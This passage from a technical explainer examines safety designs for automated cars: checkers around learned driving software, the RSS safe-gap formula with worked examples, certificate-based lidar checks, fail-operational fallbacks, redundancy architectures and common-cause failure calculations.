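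For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. The simple controller needs 0.3 seconds to take over and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the car covers 6 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking. At this speed, the recovery region ends 46 metres from the lorry. A car 30 metres away is still in the safe region because it has not hit anything, but switching then would be too late to avoid a collision. If the system checks the car's position every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch while the car is at least 48 metres away, because the car may travel 2 metres before the next check.

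Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the older 747. The second keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Simplex is harder to apply to cars because the simple controller needs to know where obstacles such as lorries are. Perception happens outside both controllers, so it stays in the trusted base. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) add in *Synergistic Redundancy* that nobody had built a simple controller that could do everything a car needs without largely copying the complex driving software.

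The doer/checker pattern requires less of the simple component, the checker. The doer, here the primary driving system, proposes an action, and the checker approves or blocks it. The checker does not have to be able to drive, but it needs a fallback that can carry out a safe manoeuvre after it blocks an action. Designing that fallback is a separate problem.

### A formula for the safe gap

A checker needs an exact definition of "unsafe". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from Mobileye, provides one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them all from hitting it. RSS expresses rules such as "do not hit someone from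 behind" and "do not cut in recklessly" mathematically.

For one car following another, the smallest safe gap d is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car may take to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at no more than B.

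The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time, assuming it accelerates as hard as allowed. The third is its braking distance from the speed it reaches by the end of that time. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car also moves forward as it stops.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests starting values of 1 second for ρ, 3.5 metres per second squared for a, 4 for b and 8 for B. With both cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the gap is

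30 + 1.75 + 140.3 − 56.25 ≈ 116 metres

Intel mentions a common German rule that the following distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives only 54 metres here. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a 116-metre gap. The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to Intel's values | Safe gap at 108 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 116 m |
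| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 85 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 86 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4 | 69 m |
| Front car may brake at 12 m/s² instead of 8 | 135 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 172 m |

According to Intel, modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the 8 usually assumed for the front car. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, the guarantee no longer applies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows which assumptions are allowed.

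When the gap falls below d, RSS requires a "proper response" from the rear car. The car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. The gap always becomes unsafe before a crash, and the formula ensures that a proper response starting at that moment prevents the crash. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the guarantee holds for the whole journey.

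The calculation also needs little computing power. A checker calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a proof-checking program to confirm the safety of the model for cars moving along a lane, and derives monitors from the verified model.

The proof assumes that b is smaller than B. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the front car at no more than 4. The formula gives a required gap of zero, even if the rear car doesn't accelerate before braking, but the rear car would close in by 4 metres before slowing to the front car's speed. This could happen with a sports car behind a lorry, so a checker that uses a different braking value for each vehicle needs a different formula.

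Response time is another weak point. The value of 1 second has to cover the whole path from sensor to brakes, but in the Autoware car from the section on control loops, about one response in a hundred took longer than that before it even reached the actuators. The formula also takes the position and speed of the front car as given, so it cannot protect a car whose perception software has missed the vehicle in front.

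### Why snow is difficult for a simple checker

Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable checker is small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is risky, and a sensitive one prevents crashes over a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional checker, which interprets the surroundings itself, cannot have all three properties.

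One example is a lidar in falling snow, where snowflakes just in front of the car reflect the laser. An algorithm can sort snowflakes from real obstacles, but it makes the checker more complex and probably impossible to verify. Without it, the checker has to use a crude threshold. If the checker brakes only when at least 10% of the readings are too close, it ignores a motorcycle that accounts for 8% of the readings, yet it may still stop on an empty road in heavy snow. A higher threshold reduces needless stops but misses larger obstacles, and a lower one does the opposite.

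Existing systems each lack a different property. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may brake too late to prevent a crash, so it is not sensitive enough. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only if it uses the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

This argument rests on experience and does not prove that no such checker can exist. Bansal and colleagues challenge it. They separate detecting that something is in the way from identifying what it is, and only identification needs a neural network. Their safety software runs beside the main driving software and finds obstacles in lidar data with a conventional algorithm whose abilities and limits they had analysed earlier. They tested it in simulation with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Its guarantees hold only under stated constraints, so the disagreement is about how much ordinary weather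 and traffic those constraints allow.

### A certificate made of signed sensor readings

Jackson and colleagues' own solution is to have the primary driving system do the difficult work and then give the checker evidence to support its result. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. The lidar version has five steps.

1. The lidar attaches a cryptographic signature to each reading, so that no other program can invent or alter one.
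2. The primary driving system removes the readings that it believes come from snow.
3. It arranges the remaining readings in rows across the lane ahead and sends them to the checker with the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed. This package is the certificate.
4. The checker verifies that every reading is genuine and lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and that no gap between neighbouring readings is too wide.
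5. If everything passes, the action goes to the actuators. Otherwise the checker blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

Each reading shows that a laser beam travelled freely to the point where it was reflected. Enough of these beams show that the lane is clear, so the checker can work without any information about snow.

Suppose the stopping distance is 40 metres, the widest permitted gap in the readings is 20 centimetres, and a box half a metre wide and half a metre high stands 25 metres ahead. The network can make either of two mistakes about the box without endangering the car, because the certificate fails in both cases. If the certificate includes a reading from the box, it fails because the box is closer than the stopping distance. If the primary driving system mistakes the box for snow and omits its readings, the certificate fails because the gap they leave is wider than 20 centimetres.

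#### What the case study built and proved

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to represent snow. The checker accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear despite the confetti. They then changed the driving software so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the checker rejected its certificates. These demonstrations do not give an error rate.

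The proof has two parts. The first, done by hand, shows that the checker's code does what its specification requires. The second shows that if a certificate meets the specification, no obstacle larger than the permitted gaps lies within the stopping distance. Z3, an automated theorem prover, checked the central step of the second part for rows of fewer than 100 readings.

The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificate has 2,162, nearly 70 times as many. All but 98 of those lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio depends heavily on counting them, which is fair because a bug in a library can be as dangerous as any other. A real car's perception software would also be far larger than this simple snow filter. The result shows that engineers can verify a useful check with very little code, but not that 32 lines would be enough for a car in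 traffic.

#### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted components still include the lidar, the checker, the low-level control software, the actuators and whatever isolates the checker from other programs. The lidar version assumed that the car was always travelling at top speed. It did not yet include signatures, although a simple method signed and verified 100 readings in 1.4 milliseconds in a timing test.

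The lidar checker relies on a lane position supplied by another source, and if that position is wrong, it may correctly confirm that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues therefore built another certificate for lane markings, using signed and dated camera images. Its checker tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, a plausible distance apart and visible in the image. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or when cars waiting at a traffic light hid them. It has 325 lines of code, ten times as many as the lidar checker, and the researchers have not formally verified it.

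A certificate requirement can block much safe behaviour if the primary driving system isn't designed for it. In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested a related idea on simulated robots that had to move through tight indoor spaces and stop within 5 centimetres of a goal. One existing planning system found routes for 119 of 139 tasks, but only 13 of those routes could be turned into motions that passed the check. A planner built around the check produced passing motions for 61 tasks. Roads are less cramped, but the comparison suggests that carmakers cannot simply add certificates to existing driving software.

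### Checkers on test tracks and in production cars

A dependability cage is a set of monitors around an automated driving system. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes two kinds. A qualitative monitor checks whether the car meets its safety requirements. A quantitative monitor checks whether the current situation resembles those that engineers tested and, if not, records it for later development.

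The qualitative monitor was built for a parcel-delivery project and tested on a model car and on a full-size vehicle at a test site. It uses the car's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that must be free of obstacles, and lidar to check that zone. It also measures the sharpness of the camera images. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a human driver, who may be in a remote control room, can release the brake. The human can also allow slower driving with a smaller zone, which makes the monitor tolerant but dependent on a person. The project did not implement the quantitative monitor, so it did not test whether a car can recognise unfamiliar situations by itself.

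Companies now pair learned driving software with separate safety software in cars on public roads. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer in the company's driverless taxis that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on such systems. Waymo would benefit commercially from a standard that favours its own design, but it also has more driverless experience than most rivals.

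Waymo calls its layer "AI-based", so it is not a small trusted base in Jackson and colleagues' sense, though it may well make the system safer. Waymo appears to have chosen a tolerant and sensitive checker over one that engineers can formally verify. It does not report in its post how often the layer intervenes.

NVIDIA supplies the Mercedes-Benz CLA with an end-to-end model for most of the driving and a conventional safety system that runs in parallel. The CLA's system assists a human driver, but Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that NVIDIA plans the same pairing for driverless taxis based on the Mercedes S-Class. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that both systems in the CLA run on a single Orin chip and that the car usually follows the learned model's path. If they do share a chip,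 they also share a power supply and memory, and a fault in any of the three could disable both.

#### Measured effects in simulation

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a rule-based checker to TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model, without retraining the model, and measured what changed. Five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. Each rule sets a limit on acceleration or steering. When the model's command exceeds a limit, the checker replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies every rule.

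The test used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contained the same danger, but one had objects or layouts that differed from those in training.

| Share of routes | Model alone | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly, familiar version | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Completed cleanly, unfamiliar version | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
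| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The checker helped most where the model was weakest. On familiar routes, it reduced completions by one route in a hundred here and about four in a hundred on another benchmark, where clean completions fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. These losses indirectly measure needless intervention, since slowing a car that is already driving well can only do harm. The completion figures for the model alone come from a public leaderboard, not a new run, so the one-point difference could have other causes. The larger gain on unfamiliar routes is more convincing.

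The rules are simple, but they rely mainly on the model's own object detections, its map of the scene and its planned path. Radar is the checker's only independent source of information about obstacles. By Jackson and colleagues' standard, the model's perception remains in the trusted base, even though the model no longer makes the final decision.

*DriveSafer* (2026) instead builds safety into the end-to-end model's training and into how it chooses a path. This reduced catastrophic failures on a driving benchmark by 48%, but it leaves no separate component that engineers could verify.

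### An obstacle that neither system detects

In one simulation by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the model misclassified a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it. The radar detected a solid object, and the checker braked. A different type of sensor helped because radar does not depend on what the wall looks like.

If neither system's sensors register an obstacle, a checker that looks for obstacles will approve a path that hits it. A certificate fails more safely because it requires evidence that the road is clear. For example, a matt black object that reflects no laser light leaves a gap in the readings, so the car stops.

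An empty road can leave the same hole. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above a flat road, a beam that passes through a point 60 metres ahead and 1.5 metres high would reach the ground only after 360 metres, which may be too far for the lidar to register a reflection. The model car probably did not have this problem, because indoors there is always a wall to reflect the beam. A full-size car would need other evidence that the upper part of the lane is free.

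The certificate can also miss small obstacles because it rules out only objects that exceed the permitted gaps in both width and height. A tall, thin pole, for example, could stand in the lane undetected. A denser grid of readings would detect the pole but make certificates harder to produce in snow.

### A needless emergency stop on a motorway

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions per hour. If it wrongly blocks one safe action in a million, it causes a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving, or about 14 times a year for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

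Bansal and colleagues treat needless overrides as a performance issue rather than a safety issue. That is hard to accept on a motorway. Suppose a car at 108 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no reason, and a driver 54 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate. The second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. If the first car had braked at 4 metres per second squared and the second still at 8, they would not have collided. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in their design's certificate software could also trigger a stop on a clear road.

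A checker could wait for three failed checks in a row before it intervenes. That would filter out most isolated errors, but it would delay the response to a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 6.7 metres. It would also do little about errors caused by spray or a metal bridge, which can repeat many times in a row.

A graded response seems better. The checker could brake gently while the evidence is weak and fully once it is strong. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues do this for red lights, applying a milder restriction when confidence is low. The drawback is a longer stopping distance when the obstacle is real. From 108 km/h, a car needs 112 metres to stop at the gentler rate and 56 at the harder one.

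### A swerve that breaks a traffic rule

Suppose a parked car pulls out and stops 23 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 72 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the automated car needs 31 metres to stop and would hit the other car at about 41 km/h. It could avoid the crash by moving 1.5 metres sideways, across a solid line into an empty lane. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it would be clear after 21.5 metres.

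A checker that treats the solid line as an absolute limit would block the swerve and cause the crash. In principle, RSS correctly allows the swerve, because one of its rules is that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. It defines a permitted evasive manoeuvre without reference to lane markings, as one that prevents the collision, ends in a safe situation and respects the car's duties to everyone else on the road.

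RSS also caps sideways acceleration during an evasive manoeuvre, and Intel suggests a cap of 0.2 metres per second squared. At that rate, moving 1.5 metres sideways takes nearly 4 seconds, in which the car travels 77 metres. Intel chose such a low value so that cars in neighbouring lanes could pass each other without counting as too close under the formula, so raising the cap for swerves would require larger gaps in ordinary traffic. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the library had not yet implemented evasive manoeuvres. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' checker can restrict a command but cannot plan a better path, so it stopped the car when the model planned a path into the oncoming lane.

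To approve a swerve, a checker has to confirm that the next lane is clear ahead of, beside and behind the car. It needs more sensors than a checker that only brakes, and it has to predict what other drivers will do, which makes it harder to verify. A designer could limit a small checker to braking and accept that it will sometimes block a swerve that would have prevented a crash.

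## How an automated car keeps control after a failure

When a checker blocks a command from the primary driving system, or the computer running that system crashes or loses power, something else has to steer and brake the car. How much of the car has to keep working, and for how long, depends mainly on whether there is a driver who can take over.

### A dead computer at 120 km/h

ISO 26262 does not define "fail-safe" or "fail-operational", and engineers have used them in conflicting ways. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) proposes defining them by how a system responds to a particular fault or combination of faults. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and enters a defined condition without unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system keeps doing its job, but less well than normal. A fail-operational system continues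 with at least its normal performance. Many engineers also call a car fail-operational when it continues at reduced performance, which is more convenient when describing a whole car.

Suppose the driving computer dies at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second.

| In the driver's seat | What has to happen | Minimum for the driving system |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | The driver steers and brakes at once | Fail-safe |
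| A passenger who is reading | The car drives on until the person takes over | Fail-degraded for at least several seconds |
| Nobody | The car drives to a place where it can stop | Fail-degraded until it has stopped |

An attentive driver can help only if the failed part stops acting and the steering still responds. *Trends in Vehicle Motion Control for Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Klomp, Jonasson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the electric motor that assists the steering. If the motor fails, it must not jam the steering, so that the driver can steer by muscle alone.

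At 120 km/h, a car must drive itself for 333 metres if a person needs ten seconds to put down a book and take the wheel. *Deriving Architectural Requirements for SAE J3016 TM Level 3 System* (2025) therefore calls for a Level 3 system that can keep driving, and begin a stopping manoeuvre, despite both hardware failures and software bugs.

If an automated car's computer stops sending commands and no one is in the driver's seat, the car becomes dangerous almost immediately. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that continues straight drifts 0.9 metres sideways within 42 metres, which is roughly enough to cross the lane marking. At 120 km/h, that takes 1.3 seconds. Klomp and colleagues set out a timeline in which emergency operation has to begin before the fault can cause a hazard, so on this bend the car has 1.3 seconds to detect the failure and switch to a fallback.

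### Why a stationary car may not be safe

If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stable stop that SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. A draft of ISO 21448 equated this condition with a safe state, but ISO's technical report on automated driving, TR 4804, distinguished the two. Stolte and colleagues also distinguish them, because the lowest-risk condition a damaged car can reach may still be too dangerous.

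Suppose a car stops in the left lane of a wet motorway, where a bend hides it from drivers more than 150 metres away. A driver approaching at 120 km/h takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. That driver needs 178 metres to stop, so hits the stationary car at 60 km/h.

A hard shoulder or lay-by is usually a better place to stop than the driving lane, but the car has to keep driving to get there. According to *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), from the Bavarian business association vbw, a fail-degraded system has to keep the car safe for a specified time until it reaches its minimal risk condition. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) mentions an estimate that finding a suitable place could take several minutes.

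Driving for those minutes is probably worth the risk if the fallback is working properly. A fallback that fails once in 100,000 hours on average has a one in two million chance of failing during a three-minute drive, which seems far smaller than the risk of stopping in a fast lane. But a fallback that can change lanes needs to see the traffic beside and behind the car, so it costs more than one that only brakes.

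If no working system can plan a route, the actuators can still carry out a stop that the car planned earlier. In the German research project UNICAR*agil*, the normal driving software continually produces an emergency path and a maximum speed for each part of it. Fu and colleagues' simplest backup uses no sensors and only stops the car. Braking from 120 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 8 seconds and 139 metres, and without sensors the car cannot react to anything that enters its path in that time.

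### Kopetz's four subsystems

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed an architecture that combines a checker with a fallback. *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, by the safety software supplier TTTech Auto, describes its four parts. The primary driving system drives the car, and the fallback continuously plans a way to stop it. A monitor checks both plans. A decision system, built as two identical and very simple units, passes one approved plan to the actuators.

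*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes what each part does after a failure. For example, a car might be in the middle lane, catching up with a lorry.

When nothing has failed, the primary driving system might plan a move to the left lane and send that plan to the monitor and both decision units. The fallback sends them its own plan for reaching the hard shoulder. The monitor checks both plans against its own picture of the surroundings. The decision units also send the monitor copies of the plans they received, so it can detect whether a faulty computer sent it one plan and the decision units another. If both plans pass the check and the copies match, the car changes lanes.

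Suppose the primary driving system fails to detect a motorcycle in the left lane. The monitor detects it and rejects the primary system's plan. The decision units then forward the fallback's plan, which the monitor has approved, and the car pulls over.

If the fallback is faulty instead, the lane change is still safe, but the car has lost its backup. Once the primary driving system registers the fault, it plans only stopping manoeuvres, so the trip ends early even though the primary system still works.

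A monitor failure is more serious because the decision units cannot forward either plan without the monitor's approval. The car then has to carry out its stored stop without checking its surroundings, even though the primary driving system and the fallback both still work.

A monitor that wrongly rejects the primary driving system's plan causes a needless stop on the hard shoulder, and one that rejects the fallback plan as well causes a blind stop. A monitor that approves everything is harder to notice, because it does no harm until another part produces a dangerous plan.

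### Fault-containment units and the 10⁻⁸ target

A fault-containment unit is a part that engineers assume fails as a whole, and that they design so its failure does not spread. If the object-recognition chip in the primary driving computer fails, they count the entire computer as lost. This is pessimistic, but it makes the analysis manageable. Kopetz's design has five such units. If the three complex ones can each be working, silent or wrong, and the two decision units can each be working or silent, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, however many chips the car contains.

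TTTech Auto assumes that the primary driving system, the monitor and the fallback may each fail in any way, including by sending contradictory messages. The decision units must be simple enough to fail only in limited ways, and lockstep processors can help ensure this.

The company's target for the whole system is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in 250,000 years for someone who drives 400 hours a year. This equals the ASIL D target for hardware, but it also covers software. Road tests alone cannot establish such a rate, because even without a single failure, 95% confidence would require about 300 million hours of driving, or 34 years for a thousand cars running day and night. Engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and how the parts depend on one another.

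The dead monitor is a problem by this measure. Drago and colleagues assume in their main example that each complex subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours, that 70% of those failures are silent, and that a stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the rate of unsafe outcomes from a silent monitor:

10⁻⁵ × 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour

This figure is a hundred times the target. Based on rough estimates, the stored stop would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time to bring it down to 10⁻⁸. A related design gives the fallback its own checker, so the fallback can still make a controlled stop if the other checker stops working. In Drago and colleagues' comparison, that design was safer than Kopetz's over the periods they studied, though it needs a fourth complex subsystem.

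### What exhaustive fault simulation proves

TTTech Auto tested Kopetz's design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. The checker starts with all parts working, tries each permitted failure and each message a faulty part might send, and repeats this from every new state until it finds no more. It covers every order of events the model allows, including those that ordinary tests can miss. The company reports that the architecture is safe and says the method can show that a design has no single points of failure.

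Such a proof holds only for the model. It shows that the rules for switching between parts are sound if the parts fail in the ways the engineers allowed, but not how often they fail or that a short circuit in one computer cannot reach the next. With a model this abstract, the engineers also have to assume that a working monitor recognises a dangerous plan, so the proof cannot show whether a real one would detect the motorcycle. And if they count every completed stop as safe, the proof leaves out the danger of stopping in the left lane.

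Fu and colleagues used the same kind of tool to prove five safety requirements for a different design, including cases where two or three parts fail. This is useful because engineers would struggle to list such combinations by hand.

### Voting and standby designs

Aircraft designers often use voting. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares a voting design with two kinds of standby design for cars.

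| Design | How it finds a wrong plan | Response to one failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Compares three complete channels | The two that agree carry on | Three safe but different plans may produce no majority |
| Hot standby | Uses self-tests or a separate monitor | A second channel, already running, takes over | Depends on detecting the fault and switching correctly |
| Cold standby | Uses self-tests or a separate monitor | A second channel starts up and takes over | The car needs control while the channel starts |
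| Kopetz's design | Checks each plan separately | Usually a controlled stop | Loss of the monitor forces a blind stop |

In the voting design, each channel needs to meet only ASIL B if the voter meets ASIL D. The voter is harder to build for a car than for a calculation with one right answer, because working channels may produce different safe plans for the same obstacle. Channels with the same software will usually agree, but they will also share its bugs. If a different team writes each channel's software, the voter needs a rule for how similar two plans must be to count as a match.

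A cold standby that takes 2 seconds to start would be too late in the bend described earlier, but it could suit a function the car can briefly do without. Even hot standby needs more than two copies of the same channel, because a disagreement between two working computers does not on its own show which is wrong.

The Autonomous, an industry group that TTTech Auto started in 2019, evaluated designs from research papers and companies. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) lists the group's six criteria as availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and cybersecurity. The group sorted the designs into monolithic ones with a single channel, symmetric ones with several similar channels, and asymmetric ones whose channels do different jobs. It found that the most suitable designs were those that combine a doer, a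 checker and a fallback, as Kopetz's does.

A design can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Voting should score well on availability, because the car can keep driving after losing a channel. However, three similar channels may all misread the same low sun, which counts against the design under SOTIF, and one attack may work on all three. The evaluation was based on qualitative judgement rather than measurement. TTTech Auto has an interest in the type of design that ranked highest, but members from other companies and universities took part, which makes the result more credible.

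Drago and colleagues, two of whom work at TTTech Auto, used a mathematical model to estimate the safety and continuity of four of these designs in driverless motorway travel. Voting kept the car running longest when its channels seldom disagreed. When they disagreed about once in 10,000 hours, voting had the worst results on both measures, because each disagreement triggered a blind stop. Kopetz's design stopped the car more often, but its safety declined more steadily, and it became safer than the best voting version only after long use.

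The model leaves out repairs, and no data from real cars supports its failure rates. It also covers 35,000 hours, more than 87 years at 400 hours a year. For a private car, the early results matter most, and they are less favourable to Kopetz's design than the long-term ones.

### When one cause disables both channels

Suppose two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and either can bring the car to a stop. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

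10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a hundred times better than the target. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. Writing λ for the failure rate and β for the shared portion, the chance becomes

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² ≈ 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is ten times worse than the target, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both channels fail in one hour |
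|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | About 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | About 10⁻⁷ |
| 12.5% | About 10⁻⁶ |

The last row uses the share in Drago and colleagues' main example. A third channel would not help if the same cause disabled all three. Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce the 1% case to 10⁻⁸, but would require driving software that fails only once in a million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the car detects a failure within the hour. If a failed channel could go undetected for 100 hours, the chance of both failing in that time would be (10⁻³)², or one in a million. That averages 10⁻⁸ per hour, which reaches the target limit even without counting failures from shared causes. A car therefore needs to test its backup regularly, for example each time it starts.

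Drago and colleagues found that changing the common-cause share hardly affected how often the car eventually ended up safe. This seems to contradict the calculation, but their model assumes that the car can still attempt a stored stop after every complex subsystem has failed, and that the simple parts never fail for a shared reason. A loss of electrical power could make both assumptions false, because it might also stop the decision units and the brakes.

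### What the channels share in a centralised car

A central computer can hold two channels on separate chips that still depend on many of the same things.

| Shared item | Event that could disable both channels | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A short circuit pulls down the supply voltage | Two supplies that disconnect from each other after a fault |
| Network | A broken switch stops or floods the backbone | A second network, preferably of a different type |
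| Software | The same input triggers the same bug | A simpler fallback written separately |
| Cooling | A pump stops and both chips overheat | A fallback that runs without liquid cooling |
| Sensors | Mud or low sun blinds the cameras | Radar or lidar mounted elsewhere |

Fu and colleagues give their safety controller its own sensors and a second network that differs from the main one. Fraunhofer names making subsystems sufficiently independent as a key challenge in implementing a design in hardware and software. The Autonomous has since worked on how to argue that subsystems are independent enough.

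Zonal wiring can make it harder to keep redundant sensors separate, because a front camera and the radar meant to back it up may share a zonal controller for power and data. Designers can connect one of them to a different controller, but the longer cable offsets some of the savings expected from zonal wiring.

Central computers can also make redundancy cheaper. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) examines cars that restart critical software on hardware normally used by less important programs. If one of two central computers fails, the other could shut down the entertainment system and use the freed memory and processor time to run the driving software. The carmaker needs less spare hardware, but the car has to stay under control while the software restarts.

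### Steering and braking without a mechanical link

Steer-by-wire replaces the mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels with sensors, cables and motors. Brake-by-wire sends the driver's braking request electronically instead of through a mechanical or hydraulic link to the pedal. In *Fail-operational architectures for automotive drive-by-wire systems*, Critical Software, which advises carmakers, expects such systems to enter production between 2026 and 2028.

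These systems need redundancy even when the driver is attentive, because the driver can no longer steer by muscle power if the electronics fail. Klomp and colleagues cite an ASIL D rating for both loss of steering on a motorway and loss of braking in a city.

Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two motors. If one fails, it must stop producing torque so that the other can still move the wheels. If the second motor can deliver all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If each motor can deliver only 60% of it, the steering is fail-degraded, which might be enough on a motorway but too weak to turn the wheels when parking. The example assumes that the ECU controlling both motors is itself fail-operational, because a fault in a single ordinary ECU could disable both.

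The car can also steer by braking the wheels on one side harder than those on the other. Klomp and colleagues suggest this as a backup that works differently from the steering motors and so should not share their faults. Steering this way slows the car, which is usually acceptable during an emergency stop. But it depends on the brakes and tyre grip, so it is of little use if a power failure disables the steering and brakes together.

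If a brake-by-wire system loses half its braking force, the stopping distance doubles. A car that could previously brake at 5 metres per second squared would need 222 metres to stop from 120 km/h, up from 111. To stop within 111 metres, it would have to slow to about 85 km/h before braking. A fault can therefore restrict automated driving to lower speeds and fewer roads without requiring the car to stop at once.

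### What BMW and Mercedes-Benz duplicate

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), a study carried out with BMW, describes the company's fail-operational driving system, which has two channels that can each drive the car. The backup channel stays ready while the main channel is active. It has its own sensors and a single ECU that plans the driving and controls the vehicle. The system has one normal mode and three fallback modes.

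BMW does not duplicate the drive unit, because the unit can safely shut down if it fails. A car that loses power to its wheels at 120 km/h can roll for about a kilometre and can reach the hard shoulder if it can still steer and brake.

*Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) examines a Level 3 vehicle control system with a similar layout. The system uses fewer parts than full duplication would, but it needs additional logic to choose the right fallback for each failed ECU or subsystem. Designing and verifying that logic offsets part of the hardware savings.

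RoboHorizon reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs its learned driving software and its conventional safety software on the same chip. If so, the CLA has less separation between them, and a chip failure could disable both at once. That is acceptable only because a driver is watching the road, so the same arrangement would not be enough for a driverless taxi.

### The cost of a complete second system

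Klomp and colleagues point out that aircraft and nuclear plants have long used triple redundancy or more, often without the car industry's cost pressure. The Space Shuttle, for example, carried five general-purpose computers. Broy and colleagues give the example of a car model that sells 500,000 a year for seven years. If a second driving computer and sensor set cost €500 per car, it would add €1.75 billion to the total cost of that model.

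Fu and colleagues call three full channels too expensive for automated cars and propose cheaper backups with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, though they acknowledge having no empirical evidence on cost. Critical Software, which has services to sell, also argues that two unequal channels cost less, weigh less and take less effort to qualify than identical ones. Safety is another reason to avoid identical channels. The second would contain the same bugs as the first, so a carmaker could pay for full duplication and still miss the 10⁻⁸ target.

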